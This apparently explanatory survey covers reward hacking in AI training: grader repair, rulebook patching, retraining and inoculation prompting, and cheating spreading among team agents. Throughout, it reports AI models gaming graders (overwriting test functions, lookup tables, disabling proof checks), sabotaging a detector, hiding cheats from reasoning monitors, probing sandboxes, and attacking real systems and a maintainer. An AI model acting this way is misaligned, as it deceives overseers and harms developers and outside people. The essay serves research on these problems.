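| State of the grader | Honest attempts that pass | Unaided attacks that succeed | Attacks using published exploits | Attacks by a model that can read the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| In a separate sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
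| After up to 15 rounds of repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

The fall from 69.9% to 12.1% is impressive, especially as the repair barely harmed honest work. Those figures are for single attempts by a model that cannot see the grader's code. Given three attempts, Opus 5 cheated successfully at least once on 17.6% of the tasks, and when it could read the grader's code, most of its attacks still worked. A model in training usually can't read its grader's code, but it gets far more than three attempts and a score after each one, so 12.1% may understate how often cheating would succeed in training.

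Repeated repairs worked better than a single large one. For comparison, the team collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task and had the fixer address them all at once, with the same safeguards for honest work. Unaided attacks then succeeded 24.5% of the time, and attacks by a model that could read the grader succeeded 83.3% of the time.

A task to fix a bug in Astropy, a software library for astronomers, shows why. At first the grader copied the hacker's whole working folder, so the hacker could replace the tests with its own. The fixer limited the copying to the one file that needed fixing and gave the grader its own tests. The hacker then used that file to replace the result-comparison function with one that did nothing. The fixer wrote a new comparison function, but the hacker's code found it in memory and overwrote it. After the fixer moved the comparisons into the tests themselves,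 the hacker faked answers for the particular test cases, skipped tests and ended the program early, until the fixer made the grader check answers independently and require that every test had run.

Most of these attacks targeted code that an earlier repair had added, so nobody could have collected them in advance. Opus 5, which could read the grader, beat the version with one repair in all three attempts and the final version in none.

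### Hundreds of fixes during one training run

Developers often learn about their graders' faults from the model they are training. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained teams of cooperating agents in 147 environments and merged 305 fixes into 114 of the code repositories behind them. Some of these fixes addressed problems other than hacks, including tasks that nobody could pass, sessions that crashed and graders with two arguments swapped. But 60 environments had shown the model some form of the answer, often in an error message or in feedback on a failed attempt.

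When the team closed one route to the answer, the agents often found another. Many of the tasks asked for a fix to an old bug in a public project, and the project's recorded history included the fix. The team deleted the later history, but a subsequent audit showed that agents in one environment downloaded the project or the fix from GitHub instead in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The team could not cut off the network entirely because some tasks need to download software. It instead built a filter outside the sandbox that allows or refuses each request based on its address and purpose.

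*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by Xiaomi's LLM-Core team on another large training run, describes the same behaviour. A model had to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest, so it installed a newer version and read the repaired code. Xiaomi's team used a "hack agent" to attack the environments, fixed the exploits it found, and repeated the process until it found no more in any environment. As with KataGo's adversaries, this may mean only that the attacker had reached its limit. The team kept auditing during training because the model might find shortcuts that the hack agent had missed.

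### A rulebook that grows with every exploit

Laws and company policies are specifications too. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked what a model would learn if it were trained with such rules as its graders and someone patched the rules after every exploit.

The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two are based on real rules whose loopholes an institution later closed, such as American rules on share trading by company insiders. The researchers took out the amendments that closed the loopholes. Another 20 systems contain loopholes the researchers planted, and the last 20 retell those in invented settings, such as a magical academy.

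In each round of training, the model is given the rules, how outcomes earn points, and an instruction to score highly, but no instruction to look for loopholes. It writes six plans in ordinary prose. Another model, acting as a simulator, matches each plan to a hidden list of possible actions, works out the consequences from fixed instructions, and adds up the points. Whenever a plan succeeds through a loophole, the system writes a patch that forbids the trick in a sentence or so of plain English and adds it to the rules for the next round.

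A plan that violates a patch earns nothing. Any other plan earns between 0 and 1 for its rank among the acceptable plans in its group, plus a bonus of 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far. A plan that sets a record can earn up to 2, but the same plan earns 0 one round later, when a patch forbids it. The model does best by finding a profitable plan that no patch yet forbids.

One system gave a traveller a point for every dollar saved on a flight and fifty points for arriving. The model proposed "hidden city" tickets, which means buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and leaving at the connection. It recommended carry-on luggage only, because airlines send checked bags to the ticket's final destination. It also advised against linking a frequent-flier account to the booking, because that would help the airline spot the pattern. By the researchers' count, this plan conflicted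 with nine of the ten real-world amendments that had closed such loopholes.

After ten rounds, the trained model's plans matched 61% of the real amendments across the 32 historical systems. A model that saw its own growing list of patches, but did not train on its scores, matched 43%. Sixty plans written at once, with no training or patches, matched 54%. Many of these loopholes were therefore easy to think of, and the model may have read about some of them. In the systems with planted loopholes, training on them directly did no better than the best of the other methods.

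Explicit safeguards made little difference. The model often refused when asked outright to hack a system, but it hardly ever refused to maximise a score. Making the penalties for bad outcomes twenty times larger delayed the first successful exploit, but most of the loopholes could still be found.

Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five of the historical systems. In two of them, on drug patents and credit cards, the model kept the underlying exploit and adapted its plans to the wording of the patches. They explain that many patches forbade the visible way of scoring points but left the mechanism behind it in place.

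The drug-patent patches are an example. In the United States, a drug company that sues the maker of a cheaper copy can delay the copy's approval for 30 months. The model's first exploit led to a patch that allows only one such delay per application, the same limit Congress enacted in 2003. Later patches limited the delay that companies can buy through settlements, the number of lawsuits per drug, and the extra protection for slightly altered versions. Each of the eventual 58 patches closes one way of keeping a cheaper copy off the market, but none makes it less profitable to keep copies off the market.

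The patches had some effect. In most of the five systems, scores peaked early and then fell, and in four of the five, none of the last round's plans passed. The evidence that the exploits survived is in the content of the later plans, not their scores. Language models also wrote the patches and ran the simulation, and a real regulator or judge can consider a rule's purpose when somebody follows only its wording. Liu and colleagues therefore present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as an estimate of real-world harm.

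### What makes a patch hold

Zarov and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their training run: "Close the property, not the symptom." They mean that a patch should make the score depend on what the designer wanted, so that tricks nobody has seen also fail, rather than only forbid a trick that someone has seen.

In one of their environments, agents had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run. The sandbox contained the test programs and an existing compiler, gcc, which the agents needed for the final steps. An agent could run gcc on every test program and store the correct outputs in a table. The designers had foreseen this and graded submissions on copies of the programs with names and spacing changed. One agent built a table that ignored names and spacing, so it gave the correct output for all 518 altered programs. It scored 1,247 points, while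 the best legitimate compiler scored 289.

The designers then altered the programs more deeply, for instance by adding redundant brackets, and the table failed on 98.6% of them. A better table could perhaps ignore brackets too. Zarov and colleagues regard newly generated test programs as the complete fix, because a table cannot contain the output of a program that did not exist when the agent made the table.

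A scoring formula can have the same weakness. A cryptography task in the same training run asked for a program that accepts valid inputs and rejects invalid ones. The grader multiplied the share of valid inputs the program accepted by the share of invalid inputs it rejected. This blocks the obvious trick of accepting everything, which scores 1 × 0 = 0. But a program that accepts each input at random with probability *r* scores *r*(1 − *r*) on average, or 1/4 if it tosses a fair coin. The same expression applies to Ofria's organisms that played dead some of the time. Zarov and colleagues calculated that a coin-tossing program would score about 12,200 points, eight times as many as a legitimate but incomplete one.

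Their remedy for this kind of task is to add the two shares and subtract 1. A perfect program gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A random one gets *r* + (1 − *r*) − 1 = 0 for any *r*, so the new formula gives no credit for any form of blind guessing, including forms no agent has tried.

Patches of this kind are possible only if the grader can observe the property. Zhong and colleagues mention a task that requires overwriting a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover it. Inside the sandbox, a file that the model overwrote before deleting looks the same as one it only deleted, so no change to the tests would let the grader distinguish them.

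The labor required also limits repairs. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2. Rajan then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack a sample of 100 tasks, sometimes with the tests in view, and it found working hacks for 23. One task called for a program that rewrites database queries, and the hack was a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

Someone must also be able to define the property. The designers of the compiler task wanted a working compiler, and nobody disputes what that means. How long a drug company should keep cheaper copies off the market is a political question, and a legislature that has not settled it can only keep banning particular tactics. This may explain why the patches in Liu and colleagues' simulation multiplied without addressing the mechanism.

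### Breaking into real software

Several of these exploits are software exploits in the ordinary sense. A submission that overwrites the grader's comparison function leaves the grader running in a state its author never intended, which is close to Dullien's definition. Rajan reports another case, from a task that required a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The submission included a command that switched off part of the checking, and the grader accepted the proof.

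Some agents in the Avalon-M1 run went beyond the grader and attacked the platform running them, for example by trying to kill the process that carried out their commands. Zarov and colleagues saw such probing in 25 environments. The attempts that did damage ended only the agents' own sessions, and the team found no agent that had obtained a password or other credentials.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Zarov and colleagues cite the incident as a reason to study how groups of agents behave under training. The agents clearly violated Hugging Face's security policy, whatever score they were trying to earn. The company can patch the hole like any other vulnerability, but the patch protects only its own servers and doesn't make the agents less likely to attack someone else's.

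## Retraining a model that has learned to cheat

Fixing a grader stops a trick from earning points but doesn't change the model that uses it. The model may try the trick again wherever a similar fault remains, so developers also try to train models not to cheat.

Training cannot remove a single act the way a patch removes a single fault. A language model uses billions of numbers to calculate how likely it is to write each piece of text. When an attempt scores well, training adjusts those numbers to make that attempt more likely. The model uses the same numbers for everything else it writes, so the adjustment also affects its behavior in situations that never came up in training. How far this change in the model's disposition spreads depends on which situations the model treats as alike.

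Corrections spread in the same way. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever it replaces the function that runs its tests. The model could become less inclined to replace that function, to cheat in general, or to cheat in ways that the developers detect. It could also stop writing test functions for users who ask for them. Any of these changes would reduce the penalties, but the developers wanted only to make the model less inclined to cheat in general.

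### How far a habit of cheating carries

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn to cheat, using a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its answer and another containing the program that checks the answer. It can cheat by rewriting the check or changing the target, and the researchers can always tell because the arithmetic is easy to verify.

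When the researchers trained eight models directly on the game, only two learned to cheat. They then had models imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before training on the game. They had kept every solution that passed the check, a common way to filter such data, so about 1.2% of the examples were successful cheats. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat when trained directly, now cheated on 96% of the test problems. It almost always disabled the check, as some of the examples had done, whereas a smaller model that had discovered cheating without examples changed the target. The cheating also carried over to ordinary programming problems.

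Some models apply learned cheating more widely than others. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after imitating the same examples. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models that had learned one set of exploits readily used others, but Qwen 3 models did so only when explicitly asked to hack. A correction might therefore generalize far enough in one model but not in another.

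MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that cheating could lead to much wider misconduct. They started with a model that had learned only to predict text and taught it some ways of cheating, either through documents describing them or through its instructions. They then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models and where those tricks worked.

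The model learned to cheat, as the team expected. It also began to deceive people, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage work, although nobody had rewarded it for this. When the team asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried in 12% of cases to make the program less effective.

Safety training on ordinary conversations corrected only part of this. According to Rogero's (2026) summary in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, the model then behaved well in casual chats but not in more complex tasks. Similarly, KataGo's training against rings protected it mainly against rings like those in its examples.

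The team deliberately taught the tricks and picked environments where they worked, so the experiment shows that such a spread can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. One plausible explanation is that models learn from human writing, in which people who cheat at one thing often behave badly in other ways. Training a model to cheat may make it act more like such a person overall.

### Penalising a cheat or throwing it away

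A December 2025 benchmark compared three remedies on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The model had to solve programming problems, and the environment tested each solution by calling a function named `run_tests`. The model could cheat by defining its own `run_tests`, which replaced the real one. It did this successfully in only 0.09% of attempts before training, but it discovered the trick within about 100 training steps and went on to cheat in about 79% of test attempts.

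The first remedy, a penalty, takes points away from any attempt a detector flags as cheating. The second, screening, discards flagged attempts so they don't directly influence training. The third changes the instructions, as described below.

With a perfect detector, both penalties and screening kept cheating below 1%, and the model became better at solving the problems honestly. Screening was slightly less effective because it did not discourage related behaviour. The model kept replacing the test function in attempts that also contained a correct solution, which the detector did not count as cheating, and some outright cheating returned. With imperfect detectors, screening failed more often than penalties. But inaccurate penalties harmed the model's programming ability more than inaccurate screening did, probably because the model learned to avoid harmless parts of the penalized solutions.

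A short calculation shows how good a detector has to be. Passing the tests earned 3 points, a properly formatted answer earned 0.5, and a flag cost 3. Let *p* be the probability that an honest attempt succeeds, *m* the share of cheats that the detector misses, and *f* the share of honest attempts that it wrongly flags. A cheat then earns 0.5 + 3*m* on average, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3*p* − 3*f*. Cheating pays when

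*m* + *f* > *p*.

If the detector misjudges 10% of cheats and 10% of honest attempts, cheating earns more reward on average than an honest attempt on any problem that the model solves less than a fifth of the time. A detector that is adequate for easy problems can therefore be inadequate for hard ones. Similarly, whether a cuckoo's host gains or loses by rejecting odd eggs can depend on how common cuckoos are.

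The calculation assumes that the detector's errors are random, but a model in training can learn which cheats the detector misses. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that with realistic detectors, models still learned to cheat in most of the runs that used penalties.

Penalties can also teach a model to stop mentioning its cheats. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

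Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features associated with cheating became 26% more frequent in its solutions, and the share of its cheats that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of cheats rose in proportion to these features, unmentioned cheats became about four times as common, while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning is probably why the model mentioned cheating less.

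Anyone judging the correction by reading the model's reasoning would have thought it was working. Ofria's organisms passed his test in a similar way, by not showing the behaviour he was filtering for.

### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

Developers use inoculation prompting to limit what a model learns from cheating during training, not to prevent the cheating itself. They tell the model to cheat, or say that cheating is acceptable, and remove that instruction after training.

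Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* by training models to imitate example answers. In one experiment, each programming problem came with a visible test, and every example answer cheated by returning the value that the test expected. The team added a sentence to each problem asking for code that would pass the visible test and fail on other inputs. They trained the model on the altered problems with the same answers, then tested it on problems without the extra sentence.

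The resulting model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained on the same answers without the added sentence. With two of the four wordings, it solved more problems than before training, although every answer it had imitated was a cheat. It had apparently learned useful things from the examples, such as how to lay out a program, without fully learning to cheat. The method also made models less likely to agree with users' wrong answers, rely on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, or write abusive replies to online posts.

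Small changes in wording can matter a lot. In the experiment on agreeing with users, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was. In most of the experiments, wordings that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to protect better against it.

A simplified example shows why that might be. Suppose training raises a model's rate of cheating on ordinary problems from 1% (odds of 1:99) to 99% (99:1), which multiplies the odds by 9,801. Now suppose an instruction to cheat already makes the model cheat 90% of the time (9:1). Training only has to multiply these odds by 11 to reach 99%. If the odds on ordinary problems also grow by a factor of 11, they go from 1:99 to 1:9, so the model ends up cheating on 10% of ordinary problems instead of 99%.

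This cannot be the whole explanation. In the programming experiment described above, none of the added sentences made the model cheat before training, probably because it had not yet learned to follow instructions, but they still protected it.

A second explanation is that a model learns to disregard its user's wishes when it cheats against them, but not when it cheats with permission. Similarly, someone hired to test a company's locks practises breaking in without learning to rob people. MacDiarmid and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. When they told their model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, it still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%. The amount of cheating it learned can't explain that drop.

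*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* also suggests that learning to cheat involves a change in how a model understands its task. The researchers penalised changes in how the model predicted the words of the task description, but left its answers free to change. This kept cheating below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%.

An innate strategy has no counterpart to this. Natural selection favours a beetle that gets food from ants, but it cannot mark the theft as allowed or forbidden. Organisms can evolve to behave differently when a cue is present, as Ofria's did when they met the test numbers. But if a cue is always present while a behaviour evolves, selection does not favour making the behaviour depend on it. A language model has already learned what permission is from its earlier training, so a sentence about permission can change what it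 learns from the same act and the same score.

Even so, the protection is incomplete. In the December 2025 benchmark, some models trained with such an instruction cheated little afterwards, but others cheated almost all the time. The most protective wording also hurt performance the most. Khalifa and colleagues likewise found that penalties preserved real performance better than inoculation did.

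The unwanted behaviour can also return when a prompt resembles the training instruction. A separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (October 2025), trained models on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave outside coding too. Models trained with an inoculating instruction could still misbehave when told "You write insecure code", a sentence they had never seen in training.

According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), other researchers attribute part of the effect to training with any fixed instruction, whatever it says. But the instruction's content must also matter, because Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in C#, worked much worse. Anthropic used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

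### Asking a model not to cheat

Asking a finished model not to cheat would be a much easier remedy than retraining it, since users could do it themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in 2025, and Rogero reproduces its results. The model cheated in 80% of attempts, both with the original instructions and with "Please do not cheat" added. Asking it not to "reward hack" lowered the rate to 70%, as did telling it that researchers would use its work to fight Alzheimer's disease. When METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, it cheated in 95% of attempts.

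The differences between the wordings may not mean much, but none of the wordings came close to stopping the behaviour. In a small rerun with OpenAI's o3, published by the AI safety course provider BlueDot, clearer instructions did not help either, but a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced it from ten runs out of ten to three. The write-up calls this effective but brittle. Unlike a polite request, a threat gives the model information about what will happen to its score.

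Newer models have a mixed record. Rogero reports that in 2026 METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. Inoculation during training had evidently not stopped this, though the technique is mainly meant to keep cheating from spreading to other misconduct. On METR's main suite of software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated. Some models cheat even after citing, in their reasoning, the instruction not to.

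But *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes conditions under which a plain prohibition mostly worked. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade cheating, and an honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. Agents running GPT-5.6-Luna cheated only 7% of the time when they worked alone. The tasks differ from METR's, so the two results do not show that models have become more obedient.

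### When a teammate has already cheated

The prohibition became much less effective once the agents worked in teams. Vaid gave each team a shared record of its members' code submissions, each labeled as accepted or not. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents cheated.

A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty and they could not yet see anyone else's work. Vaid traced this to one sentence: agents were told in the team instructions that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone and received that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive it.

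Rejecting a cheat gave little protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labeled as rejected, 59 still cheated. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Announcing a software vulnerability can similarly backfire.

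Vaid suggests that agents may treat the label as permission, or may simply take a method from the record, since the cheat was the only passing code they could see. Both probably contribute. Labels changed how often agents copied the exact cheat, but many copied one they knew the reviewer had rejected.

The models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed fixed throughout. The cheating spread by copying, as a learned trick does among animals, rather than by inheritance. It also persisted for a while when Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

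Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating, so retraining is not the only possible repair. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. But once the record listed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

How a developer trains a model seems to matter too. Claude Opus 5.5 never broke the rule, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so Opus 5.5 might still cheat in other circumstances.

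### Does the exploiter know what the designer wanted?

Opus 5.5 could evidently tell that the test was faulty and that passing it was not the goal. Models that do cheat can often tell that cheating is not wanted. METR reported in 2025 that the models it caught cheating showed awareness that users did not want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked. Rogero quotes OpenAI models that wrote during training about looking for the "simplest hack" and a way to "fudge" a result. Some models also cite a rule before breaking it, so they at least know the rule exists.

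The comparison with *Sceptobius*, the rove beetle that takes its hosts' hydrocarbons, is weaker for such models, because nothing suggests that the beetle has any concept of what the ants' check is for. A model that can explain why a shortcut defeats the purpose of a test is more like an accountant who knows what a tax law was meant to achieve and uses the loophole anyway. Developers can also tell such a model what they want or change what it believes about its situation, which no biologist can do with a beetle.

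There is some evidence that a model's beliefs about its grader affect what it does. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, taught versions of o3 different assumptions about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program rewarded. When people's instructions conflicted with what the grader rewarded, o3 favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed. This suggests that the model can represent both what people want and what will score well, and that training made it give more weight to the score.

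The opposing view is that what a model says about its intentions may be unrelated to why it cheats. Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing that condemns cheating, so they would probably call a shortcut wrong whether or not that judgement played any part when they took it. Training can also shape how a model answers questions about a task separately from how it does the task. Qwen3-4B learned to replace its test function without writing out any reasoning. In Google's accidental experiment, the model came to talk less about cheating, but its rate of cheating did not fall.

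Written reasoning can also mislead when it gives a rationale for the exploit. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of the cheating episodes in his benchmark, and Rogero quotes Thaman's comment that models often frame exploits as "legitimate problem-solving". A model that writes this may have misunderstood the task, or it may have written a justification that didn't influence its choice.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported a particularly clear gap between what a model said and what it did. During a security test that July, Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when asked separately, it often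 said that attacking would be harmful.

This is strong evidence that a model can state the right judgement and not act on it. It doesn't show that such judgements never influence behaviour, because people also sometimes do things they know are wrong. To test whether a model's judgements influence what it does, researchers have to change what it has reason to believe about a shortcut, keep everything else the same, and see whether its behaviour changes.

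Vaid's experiments with labels come close to this. Agents copied the same cheat more often when the record marked it as accepted. Vaid also studied a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a probe, a simple program trained to read one kind of information from a network's internal activity. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant being told that cheating was permitted, seeing an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and seeing the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The uncertainty ranges for these scores overlap, so the probe adds only modest support. The agents' behaviour is better evidence, and it suggests that models use information about what is allowed, but that a working example of how to pass often outweighs it.
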